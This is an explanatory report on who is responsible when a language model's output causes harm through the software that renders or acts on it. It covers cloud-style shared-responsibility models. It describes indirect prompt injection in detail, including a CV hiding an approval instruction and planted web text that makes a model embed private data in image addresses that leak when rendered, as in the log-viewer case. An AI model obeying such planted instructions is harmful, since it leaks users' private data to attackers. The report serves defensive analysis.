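# Who owns failures that arise between an AI model and the software that displays or acts on its output

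## How a model's output reaches the user, and who controls each step

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. It needs other software to display a picture, open a web page or delete a file based on its output, and a different company often writes that software. Some harms arise only when the model and this software interact, such as when a chat window loads an image because the model's answer contained its address, or a program runs a command because the output contained it. Such a harm is an interface failure. It is hard to settle who owns one, because the company that trained the model and the company that built the chat window can each point to a component that worked as designed.

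Six parties are commonly involved. The model developer trains a model and offers it to others, often alongside its own chat product. The application builder makes a product on top of a model and decides what happens to the output. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or university, provides the finished product to its staff or customers. The makers of shared protocols and display libraries supply parts that the builder did not write, as do the companies behind browsers and messaging services. The user types the question and sometimes approves an action.

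### From the model to the screen

Suppose an employee asks a workplace assistant to summarise a document from a supplier. The application first assembles a prompt from the builder's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the employee's request and the text of the document. It sends the prompt to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model returns only a string of characters. The application can check that string, change it or throw it away before passing it to the renderer, the software that turns the text into what the employee sees.

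Most chat products treat the model's output as Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images. The renderer converts it into a formatted page, which the browser displays, fetching any images from wherever they are stored.

| Step | Who controls it | What that party decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | Application builder, sometimes with the deploying organisation | Which instructions and documents the model receives |
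| Producing the text | Model developer | How the model is trained, and its default format |
| Receiving the text | Application builder | Whether to check or alter it |
| Converting it for display | Application builder, often with someone else's display library | Which notation becomes a live link or image |
| Fetching images and previews | Browser or messaging company, within limits the builder sets | Whether to contact an outside address without a click |
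| Reading, clicking, approving | User | Whether to go ahead |

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it set the model to answer API calls without Markdown by default, because some developers' applications cannot render it. Dartmouth College's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* warns people who use the model for code or equations in the college's Dartmouth Chat tool that the formatting will be missing. It suggests a system prompt asking for the old format. OpenAI's default was sensible for developers in general but suited Dartmouth's renderer badly, which caused a harmless mismatch rather than a malfunction.

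Images turn the same arrangement into a security problem. A web address can hold information as well as a destination, and whoever runs the destination server receives the whole address. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes the attack in D3FEND's *LLM Response Rendering*. An attacker gets a model to include an image in its answer, using an address that points to the attacker's server and contains private information from the model's context. The user's application loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The image can show anything, and the user may notice nothing because the renderer hides the address.

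OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) covers the same danger and describes a defence built into the product around the model. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software checks whether an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If it has not, the product either warns the user or tells the model to try another site. OpenAI considered a plain list of trusted sites too weak, since a trusted site can forward a request elsewhere. It also considered such a list too irritating, since frequent warnings train people to click through them. This second objection matters for ownership because the user nominally controls the last step, but how well users exercise that control depends on how often the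 builder interrupts them.

Messaging companies control a similar step. When someone posts a link in Slack or Discord, the service fetches the page to build a link preview, the title and picture that appear under the message. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, pointed out that a chatbot with access to private data could post a link whose address contains some of that data, and fetching the preview would then leak it even if no one opened the link. The messaging company built the feature and chose the default setting, but a chatbot's builder can turn previews off for messages the chatbot posts to Slack.

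### Indirect prompt injection

In both leaks, an outsider has to influence what the model writes. The outsider usually does this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document, page or message that a model will later read. The model may follow them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate with no direct access to the recruiter's system hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it.

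The title compares the attack with an older flaw, in which a website's database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers learned to fix that flaw by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, and builders can mark which text is data, but David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack, and advises limiting the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do.

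OpenAI's experience fits this, though the evidence is the company's own. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safety training leads ChatGPT to refuse in most of the attacks the company knows of. However, one email attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests with a particular user request. The model developer's training clearly helps, but an application builder who treats it as a guarantee has taken on a risk, knowingly or not.

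### From the model to an action

The path from output to action differs from the path to the screen mainly at the end. Suppose the employee now asks the assistant to file the supplier's document and email a colleague. Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model produces a structured request naming a tool and the details to use, another program carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model as more text.

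Control over a tool request depends on which program carries it out. For most tools on Anthropic's platform, the builder writes the tool and runs it. For a few common jobs, such as editing files or operating a browser, Anthropic publishes the request format and has trained Claude, its model, to use it well, but the builder's application still does the work and can refuse. For web search and some other tools, Anthropic's own servers run the tool. The builder switches the tool on but usually sees each request only after it has run, so the chance to inspect it beforehand lies mostly with Anthropic. Builders who want to inspect requests before they run can use their own tool instead.

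Many products use tool connectors, software that lets a model read from or act on another program. Anthropic introduced the best-known standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the "host" is the application, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the "server" is the connector that offers the tools. Inside the host, a "client" handles the link to each server. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the context it needs, handles the user's permissions and enforces security policy. Whoever builds the host can therefore see and control more of the process than anyone else.

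The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) divides the duties more finely. Servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up what they return. Clients "SHOULD" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user what will be sent before sending it. In standards documents, a capitalised "MUST" is an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason. The Model Context Protocol overview also includes the line that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the specification's own rules give such words their binding sense only in capitals, so in a dispute the line is weaker support for a firm duty than it first appears.

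The maker of the protocol cannot make anyone comply either. The same overview acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves them to implementors. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the July 2026 version went further, moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. An optional extension also lets connectors place forms, charts and video players inside the conversation, so a connector's maker may now control part of the screen as well as the action.

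### The confused deputy

This sort of problem predates language models. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone else induces to use its own authority for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, where staff had given it permission to write. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging notes, and the compiler, using its own permission, overwrote the records.

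Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the notes, which was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when staff gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to mark which one it was using at a given moment. Hardy proposed tying each permission to a specific file, so that users could pass on only the access they already had.

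Language models fit the pattern, with one difference that David C stresses. Engineers can repair a deputy like the compiler by keeping its authorities separate, but a model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably separate text from different people. The model itself runs nothing, so its authority comes from whoever connected it to the mailbox or the database. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. As with Hardy's compiler, a safe assistant can become unsafe when someone gives it a new permission, even though nobody has changed the model or the mailbox software.

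Security guidance from the Model Context Protocol (2025) also uses the phrase more narrowly, for connectors that stand between users and an outside service, where an attacker may gain access without the user's proper consent. The confused program here is the connector, and the model may have behaved normally.

### What counts as an interface failure

A failure belongs in this category if each component did what its maker intended and the harm required both the model's output and the way other software handled it. The image leak qualifies. It would not have happened if the application had shown the answer as plain text, which would have triggered no request, or if the model had written an ordinary summary. OpenAI analyzes attacks similarly, saying that an attacker needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the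 wrong context.

Errors made by the model alone don't count as failures between the model and the software. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, the answer would mislead a reader just as badly on paper. Bugs in the software alone don't count either, such as when a chat product shows one customer's history to another regardless of what the model wrote.

The test's weak point is the word "intended". It seems more useful to read it as the component's normal, documented function than as what the developer wants. Assistant models are built to follow instructions in the text they receive, and no developer can yet offer one that always distinguishes the user's instructions from a stranger's. On this reading, a model that follows a planted instruction and a renderer that loads an image are both working normally. If "intended" meant what the developer wants, every successful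 injection could be called a model error, because developers do not want their models to obey a stranger's hidden text, and many train against it.

The parties may not share the blame equally for a failure that passes the test. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers output that an application passes to other software without adequate checks. It separates this from overreliance on wrong answers and advises builders to check a model's output as they would any user's input. An application that feeds a model's text straight into a system's command line meets both conditions for an interface failure, but most security engineers would still ask the builder to fix it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list puts prompt injection first, excessive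 agency (giving a model more power than it needs) third and improper output handling last. One image leak can involve all three, so a failure's category in such a list doesn't reliably show who owns it.

### Five meanings of "owning" a failure

Owning a failure can mean that a party should have prevented it, should have detected it, must disclose it, must repair it, or must pay for it. People often switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument, and even a single leak can have different owners under different meanings.

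If the supplier's document in the workplace assistant example contained hidden instructions that leaked data through an image request, the model developer might have prevented the leak with better training, and the builder by refusing to load images from unknown addresses. Responsibility for detecting the leak is harder to assign. The developer's systems handled the text but not the display, and the employee's browser requested the image directly from the attacker, so the builder's records may show only an answer with a picture in it. The deploying organisation may have to tell its customers that their data was leaked, although it did not write the software and cannot repair it. Volunteers who maintain a display library may have to make the repair. Who pays depends on the law and on contracts that the parties probably signed before anyone had thought about leaks through images.

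One company often fills several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, builds ChatGPT, and makes a browser, Atlas, that uses the same check on addresses. Anthropic trains Claude, introduced MCP, makes host applications, and runs some tools on its own servers. A company in this position can prevent the failure at several points, and any dispute over whose component was at fault is mostly between its own teams. Small technical choices can also change who fills a role. A university that writes the system prompt for its own chat tool takes on part of the application builder's job, and a builder that replaces its own search tool with Anthropic's leaves the model developer to run the search.

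## Finding which component could have stopped the failure

Anyone assigning responsibility for an interface failure can start by writing down the path the text took, from the document the model read to the harm. They then ask of each component on that path whether changing it alone would have prevented the harm. Usually the answer is yes for more than one component, so they finish by comparing who knew about the risk, who was able to act, what each change would have cost and how many users it would have protected. People who start with this comparison tend to pick the company they already distrust, or the richest one, and then look for a component to justify their choice.

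### Recording the path

A useful record lists every piece of software that handled the text, who ran it and which default settings applied when the failure occurred. It also covers what each party could see, including any gaps in the application builder's logs.

The record should include every copy of the model's output, even those users were never meant to see. Besides showing output on the user's screen, products copy it into logs, review queues and test pages, each of which may have its own renderer. The record should also name the model that actually answered, since some products send certain requests to an older model than the one they name.

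### Changing one component at a time

For each component, the investigator asks whether the harm would still have happened if that component had behaved differently and everything else had stayed the same. This is a version of the "but-for" test that lawyers use for causation. It rules out answers such as "everyone should have been more careful", which give the duty to no one in particular.

The party must also have been able to make the change at the time. "The model should never follow planted instructions" fails this test because nobody knows how to build such a model. "The developer should have used its newer training method" may pass, though the method would have stopped the failure only with some probability. Software that refuses to load outside images would certainly have stopped a leak through those images.

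If the planted text also asked for a clickable link, blocking the image might only have delayed the leak until the user clicked. The investigator should test whether each change would have prevented the harm, not just whether it would have blocked the mechanism that caused it.

The test can also miss the responsible components when two of them could each have caused the failure alone. Suppose an application shows a leaking image to a user, and an administrator's page later shows the same image to an administrator. Repairing only the application would not have prevented the leak, because the administrator's page would still have loaded the image. Repairing only the administrator's page would not have prevented it either, so each company could truthfully argue that its own repair would have made no difference. When no single repair would have prevented the failure, the investigator should try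 changes in pairs and treat both companies as having had something to fix.

### Why the cause and the best defence can differ

The component that could have stopped a failure may not be the one that caused it. People looking for the cause usually look for whatever behaved oddly, which in an image leak is the model, because it put a bizarre web address into an ordinary summary. Finding what could have stopped the leak means looking for a step that the text had to pass through and that somebody could easily have blocked. In Hardy's compiler story, the staff who granted the extra permission were better placed to prevent the accident than the programmer was.

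With language models, the gap between causing a failure and being able to prevent it is often wider. Nobody can fully repair the model, but a renderer that blocks images from unknown addresses will block them however well planted text persuades the model. An investigator may conclude that the model caused a failure and that a small change to the display code would have prevented it. The investigator then knows who should have acted, or should act now, but not who should pay for the damage. The finding also does not excuse a model developer who could have done better.

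### The OpenAI log viewer

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a good example. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors and benefits from this kind of publicity, but OpenAI later confirmed the flaw.

For its demonstration, the company built a mock version of a tool that banks use to check customers' identities. Such tools mix passport details and financial records with material from the open web. The mock tool drew on six sources, one of which was web content containing a planted instruction. When the user chose a suggested question, the model followed the instruction and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the customer's private data.

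The application used a second model to check answers before display. That model flagged the answer, and the user never saw it. But OpenAI keeps logs of these conversations for developers, and a developer looking into a flagged conversation would probably open it there. The log page treated the stored answer as Markdown and loaded the image, which sent the customer's data to the attacker.

The application's own defence had, in effect, led the developer to the leak. Other common defences, such as stripping images from answers or showing users only plain text, had the same weakness, because the log page would still display the original answer. In PromptArmor's example of Perplexity, an AI search product, removing an image left a strange, empty answer. A user might reasonably give that answer a thumbs-down, which might lead a developer to open the log. All of this was a demonstration, and PromptArmor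 reported no real victim.

| Component | Would a change there alone have stopped this leak? | What the change would have involved |
|---|---|---|
| The bank tool's web source | Yes | Giving up outside material that the tool needs for its checks |
| The model | Some of the time | Better training, with no guarantee |
| The check inside the application | No | It had already blocked the answer, but the log held a copy |
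| OpenAI's log page | Yes | Showing plain text, or refusing outside images |
| The developer reading the log | Yes | Staying away from a page with no known fault |

The log page is by far the best candidate. Developers open it to read what a model wrote, which rarely requires loading an image from a stranger's server. Plain text would arguably serve them better, because it shows the suspicious address that an image hides. The choice is harder in ChatGPT, where people do want images, but the log page didn't need anything as elaborate as ChatGPT's address check.

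Fixing OpenAI's log page would also have helped many more people than a better filter in the bank tool, which would have protected only one bank's customers. The log page serves developers who use either of two programming interfaces, including the one OpenAI recommends by default for new AI features.

OpenAI also had reason to know about the danger. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, dates the first report of image leaks in ChatGPT to April 2023. OpenAI's first defence, that December, covered only the ChatGPT website. A closer precedent was at Microsoft, which in 2023 fixed the same kind of leak in a page where its customers try out models, as described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*.

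Knowledge within a company may not reach everyone who works there, though. In early 2026 the same researcher reviewed OpenAI's newer defences in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* and warned that some of its developers might not know the defences existed. The log page is consistent with that warning, although outsiders cannot tell what its team knew. Whether the team knew makes little difference to a customer, because OpenAI ran the page, had met the flaw before and had already built a defence against it elsewhere.

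PromptArmor submitted its report on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that screens vulnerability reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor sent a reproducible demonstration three days later and answered questions from 24 to 26 November. On 4 December the report was closed as not applicable. PromptArmor published its findings, and on 22 January 2026, 66 days after the first submission, OpenAI reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI had not seen the original report because outside triagers had handled it.

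Bugcrowd's staff had the details of this flaw from November but could not change the log page. The people who could change it apparently learned of the flaw only after publication. It still seems fair to hold OpenAI responsible for the delay, since it chose this arrangement, but that is a criticism of how it receives reports, separate from the flaw in the page.

In July 2026, PromptArmor's timeline still ended with "fix is underway", and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the fix is complete. A builder who uses these logs should ask OpenAI whether it is. Until OpenAI gives a clear answer, it would be safer to read flagged conversations in a tool that shows only plain text.

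PromptArmor also found this behaviour in the preview screens where developers test assistants before release, and in OpenAI's starter application for developers. OpenAI can fix its log page for everyone at once, but developers who have copied the starter code have to apply any correction from OpenAI to their own copies.

### The duty of software that receives model output

OWASP's entry on improper output handling gives a general rule for such cases. Software that receives a model's output should treat it as untrusted and check it like any user's input. The entry also advises preparing the text for where it will be used. Characters that are harmless in a plain document can start a command in a web page, and different characters can do the same in a database, so no single round of cleaning makes text safe everywhere.

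That detail settles the log viewer case fairly clearly. The bank tool treated the answer as untrusted and blocked it, but the log page received the same answer by another route and displayed it. The builder could not have cleaned the text on OpenAI's behalf, because the log held the model's original output. If the rule placed the duty only on "the application", the investigator would find that the application had complied and would have no other component to examine. Placing the duty on each receiver leads the investigator to the log page. OpenAI owed the check there because it made the page, whatever it also owed as the developer of the model.

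OWASP also recommends logging and monitoring model output to spot attacks. This is sensible, but PromptArmor's demonstration shows that every log a person can open is another receiver and needs the same caution as the product it monitors.

The rule to treat model output as untrusted is less helpful when the output is a request for action. In one of OWASP's examples, a chat tool turns users' requests into database commands, and a user asks it to delete every table. The resulting command may be well formed, so cleaning it would achieve nothing. The builder instead has to limit permissions by deciding which commands the tool may run and who may ask for them. This takes more judgement than stripping out an image and is more likely to annoy customers who wanted the feature.

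Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had a similar argument in July 2007. Security researchers had shown that a malicious page in Microsoft's Internet Explorer could start Firefox and pass it a link containing extra commands, which Firefox then ran. Internet Explorer had not neutralised certain characters in the link, and Firefox had not checked the link when it arrived. Microsoft denied that its browser was at fault, arguing that a sending program cannot recognise valid input for every program it might open, so the receiving program has to check. Mozilla thought Internet Explorer should have cleaned the link, but it changed Firefox within about a week.

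Mozilla's complaint became awkward later that month, when Mozilla had to fix Firefox again because it was also passing uncleaned links to other programs. Microsoft's position weakened too in November, when it issued an update for a related flaw in the way Windows itself handled links.

Both companies were partly right. Mozilla could protect Firefox users immediately, without anyone's permission. A change by Microsoft could have protected the users of every program that Internet Explorer might open, including programs whose makers had never heard of the problem. The investigator's questions about speed and reach therefore had different answers, and it made sense for both companies to make repairs.

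Internet Explorer was conventional software, so Microsoft could have written code that neutralised the dangerous characters every time, but a model developer can only make bad output less frequent. This difference favours putting more of the duty on the receiver.

### How much the model can prevent

Safeguards can reduce successful attacks and still leave many. When Anthropic began trials of its Chrome extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic later reported 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone in a browser, and 1.4% with improved safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. The tests differed, so the figures do not form a single trend, and all of them are now out of date.

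A success rate means little without the setting and the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported two results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

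The fullest recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, two months before *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version. The results cover two kinds of safeguard. "Probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" combines the probes with a second check that can block dangerous actions.

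| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios (probes) |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios (probes) |
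| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios (auto mode) |

The coding and computer-screen tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security-testing company Gray Swan. They deliberately favour the attacker by letting it practise on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know the system they are targeting, and making hundreds of attempts would increase their chance of being noticed. The 56.87% is therefore a stress-test result and should not be used as a forecast. The browser test has the opposite weakness, because its attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to Fable 5.1. A determined attacker might succeed more often than the 0% result suggests.

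Fable 5.1 comes with a filter for cybersecurity misuse, and requests that trigger it go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through one of these, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent misuse, but it increased exposure to these attacks by sending requests to the older model.

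Anthropic attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor on this test almost entirely to the substitution, and is working on how its filters interact. That attribution calls for some caution, because the filter presumably catches the requests that look most like hacking, which may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. Anyone tracing such a failure would still have to record the rule that chooses between models as a component, not just "Fable 5.1", and Anthropic controls that rule.

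Gray Swan also runs the closest thing to an independent comparison, although model developers helped create it and publish the results in their own documents. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation were also partners. The benchmark draws on public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI models. Gray Swan kept about 1,800 attacks that worked well across several models and were meant to cause harms such as data theft, deleted files and unauthorised payments.

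On this benchmark, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% over 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI tested a version with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without its protections specific to planted instructions but with its general misuse filters. The sets of attacks also differed slightly.

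A model's score can change without retraining. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% over 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%. In between, the reported benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had started to include the switch to older models. The article's headline also needs some care. In Anthropic's September browser test, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, but 2.09% of attempts succeeded without the extra safeguards. The zero is a result for Anthropic's product, so a builder who buys only the model should not expect to match it.

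OpenAI's internal results need similar care. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI generates these attacks with an automated system called GPT-Red and uses the same approach to train its models. That training may partly explain why the failure rate was 0.21% in these tests but 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The number of attempts also explains part of the gap, because the 0.21% is an average per query and the 8.5% allows 15 tries.

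Data can also leak without an attacker. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with vague instructions and confusing permissions, and Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of cases. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation left that figure roughly unchanged, at 4.5%. The same policy cut unauthorised transactions by the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. Instructions from outside the model can evidently reduce some failures a lot without affecting others, so builders have to test whether they reduce the specific failure they are worried about.

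### A hypothetical with round numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A workplace assistant reads 50,000 documents with planted instructions over a year, and its model follows the instructions in 1% of them, causing 500 leaks. Of these, 400 occur through images and 100 through other routes, such as links that users click or emails that the assistant sends.

A renderer that loads no outside images stops the 400 leaks that go through images and leaves the other 100. A model ten times better at resisting, with the old renderer, leaves 50. Making both changes leaves 10. The new renderer stops fewer leaks than the better model here, but its maker could probably make the change this week and could predict the result for images exactly. If 95% of the leaks had gone through images, the renderer alone would have left 25, fewer than the better model. An organisation therefore needs to know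 how data leaves its product before it can tell which repair should come first.

The 1% figure also depends on treating each document as an independent attempt, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. Anthropic makes this point about email, where an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every assistant that summarises it. Gray Swan's results suggest that successes do cluster. Against Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, 0.6% of single attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or about 8.6%. Gray Swan measured 6.5%, evidently because some scenarios were much easier to break than others.

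In the worst version of the example, an attacker finds wording that always works on this assistant and puts it in all 50,000 documents. The model's average resistance would then offer almost no protection. The renderer would still block outside images, although the attacker could switch to links or emails.

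## Dividing responsibility by layer, as cloud computing does

Tracing a failure shows who could have stopped it, but only after the harm has happened. Cloud companies try to assign responsibility in advance by publishing a shared-responsibility model, which lists the security duties that belong to the provider and those that belong to the customer. Several organisations have now written versions for AI. The cloud model has been in use for years, and its record gives some idea of what to expect from the AI versions.

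### How the cloud model works

A company that uses cloud computing rents computers, storage or finished software over the internet instead of running its own. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets out a typical division of responsibility. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which means the buildings, machines, network and the software that divides one machine among many customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which means whatever it puts there.

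The division of responsibility depends on how much the customer rents. A customer that rents a bare server ("infrastructure as a service") must update the operating system, configure the firewall and secure its own programs. If it rents only storage, Amazon runs the operating system, and the customer decides who may read the files. With "platform as a service", the provider runs the machines and tools, and the customer writes an application on top. With finished software, such as an email service ("software as a service"), the provider does most of this work. According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, the customer is always responsible for its data, devices and accounts, and for controlling access.

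The term "shared responsibility" is slightly misleading, because the arrangement divides duties between the provider and the customer and rarely makes both answerable for the same one. For example, AWS lists security updates as a shared duty, but it updates its own infrastructure and customers update their own operating systems.

Each party is mostly responsible for what it controls, which is sensible. Amazon cannot know which of a customer's files are secret, and the customer cannot replace a faulty lock in Amazon's building. The list also corrected a common mistake. Early customers often believed that the provider would safeguard anything they stored in the cloud, according to *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis by the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

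### Capital One and the metadata service

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One revealed that an intruder had taken the personal information of 106 million people in the United States and Canada, which the bank kept on AWS. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), Capital One had misconfigured a firewall that it ran on AWS, and the intruder used the firewall to relay requests to Amazon's "metadata service". This service gives a rented server temporary credentials for the other resources it is allowed to use. The firewall was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its position inside the system to relay an outsider's requests.

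The breach appears to be the customer's fault under Amazon's list of duties, because customers configure their own firewalls and this one had done it badly. Fortune (2019) reported that both companies stressed the flaw was "not specific to the cloud". But it also quoted Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, who thought AWS's technical setup had made the breach "much worse".

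US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren took up that argument in October 2019 and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. According to CIO Dive (2019), they wrote that a researcher had publicly demonstrated this kind of attack on AWS in 2014. Another had warned Amazon in August 2018 and recommended precautions like those of Google and Microsoft, whose clouds already had mandatory protection. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, the senators concluded that Amazon "shares some responsibility for the theft".

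Amazon answered, as reported in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, that the technique was one of many steps the intruder took after getting in, and that other methods would also have worked. This is a proper objection under the but-for test. If Amazon was right, a safer metadata service would only have made the intruder try another method. Even so, Amazon's two main competitors had thought the protection worth imposing on everyone, and Amazon began to offer its own version in November 2019.

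The commission acknowledged the letter and would not comment on a possible investigation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), a US bank regulator, fined Capital One, the customer, $80 million for not properly assessing the risks before moving to the cloud and for being slow to correct the deficiencies. The case concerned a bank's duties, so the fine was not a finding that Amazon had none.

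Amazon's safer metadata service was optional at first, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) describes the slow move to requiring it. The quickest way to start a server from AWS's website began to require the new version in November 2023, and newly released types of server were to require it from mid-2024, more than four years after its launch. AWS said in the announcement that both versions were "fully secure" and that the new one only added protection.

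Few customers enforced the new version when the choice was left to them. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells cloud monitoring, estimated that as many as 93% of rented Amazon servers did not enforce it in September 2022. Its *From detection to enforcement* puts the share that did at 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, and Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, put it at half. Some of the rise came before Amazon's widest changes, so the new defaults explain only part of it. But Tafani-Dereeper found that older servers lagged behind. This fits with AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, which explains that a new default applies to new servers and that customers have to change existing ones by hand.

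The Capital One theft was close to an interface failure in this report's sense. The metadata service worked as its makers intended when it gave credentials to a server that requested them, and the damage came from combining that service with a firewall the customer had misconfigured. The list of duties covered the firewall and the infrastructure but not the interaction between them, so most of the attention went to the customer's mistake.

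### Storage buckets and the importance of defaults

Amazon's storage service, S3, followed a similar course. It keeps files in containers called buckets, and for years companies leaked data by leaving them open to anyone. Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach* notes that customers were responsible for securing their buckets. In April 2023 Amazon began to block public access by default on every new bucket. This changed what happens when a customer does nothing, but not the division of duties. Customers can still make a bucket public, and AWS still tells them that permissions are their job.

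Google Cloud is unusually open about this weakness. It tells customers that the shared-responsibility model "stops short" of giving them better security, and that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration. It promotes "shared fate" instead, in which the provider supplies safe starting configurations, firmer advice and help with insurance. Google has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells some of these things, but its criticism fits the Capital One case well. The term "misconfiguration" can also obscure the provider's role, because it covers cases where the customer left the provider's unsafe default unchanged.

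Customers of AI services already show the same habit of keeping defaults. The AI service in Microsoft's cloud comes with long-lived access keys by default, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations there leave them in place. Only 17% of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, use Bedrock's own access keys. The services and their customers differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the default.

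For an image leak, a table that names the application builder as owner of the display is only partly useful. Whoever draws it up also needs to know whether the display library loads outside images by default, because most builders will probably keep the default.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft has adapted its cloud responsibility model to AI by dividing an AI product into platform, application and usage layers. The platform runs the model and returns text. The application provides the user interface, assembles the prompt and connects the model to other software. The usage layer covers who may use the product, what policies apply and what training users get. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks".

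Displaying the model's output is part of the application layer. If an employee uses one of Microsoft's finished Copilot assistants, Microsoft handles the display and is responsible for checking outside images. If a bank rents a model from Microsoft and builds its own chat window, the bank is responsible for that check. The investigator in the previous section would have reached the same answer by tracing the text.

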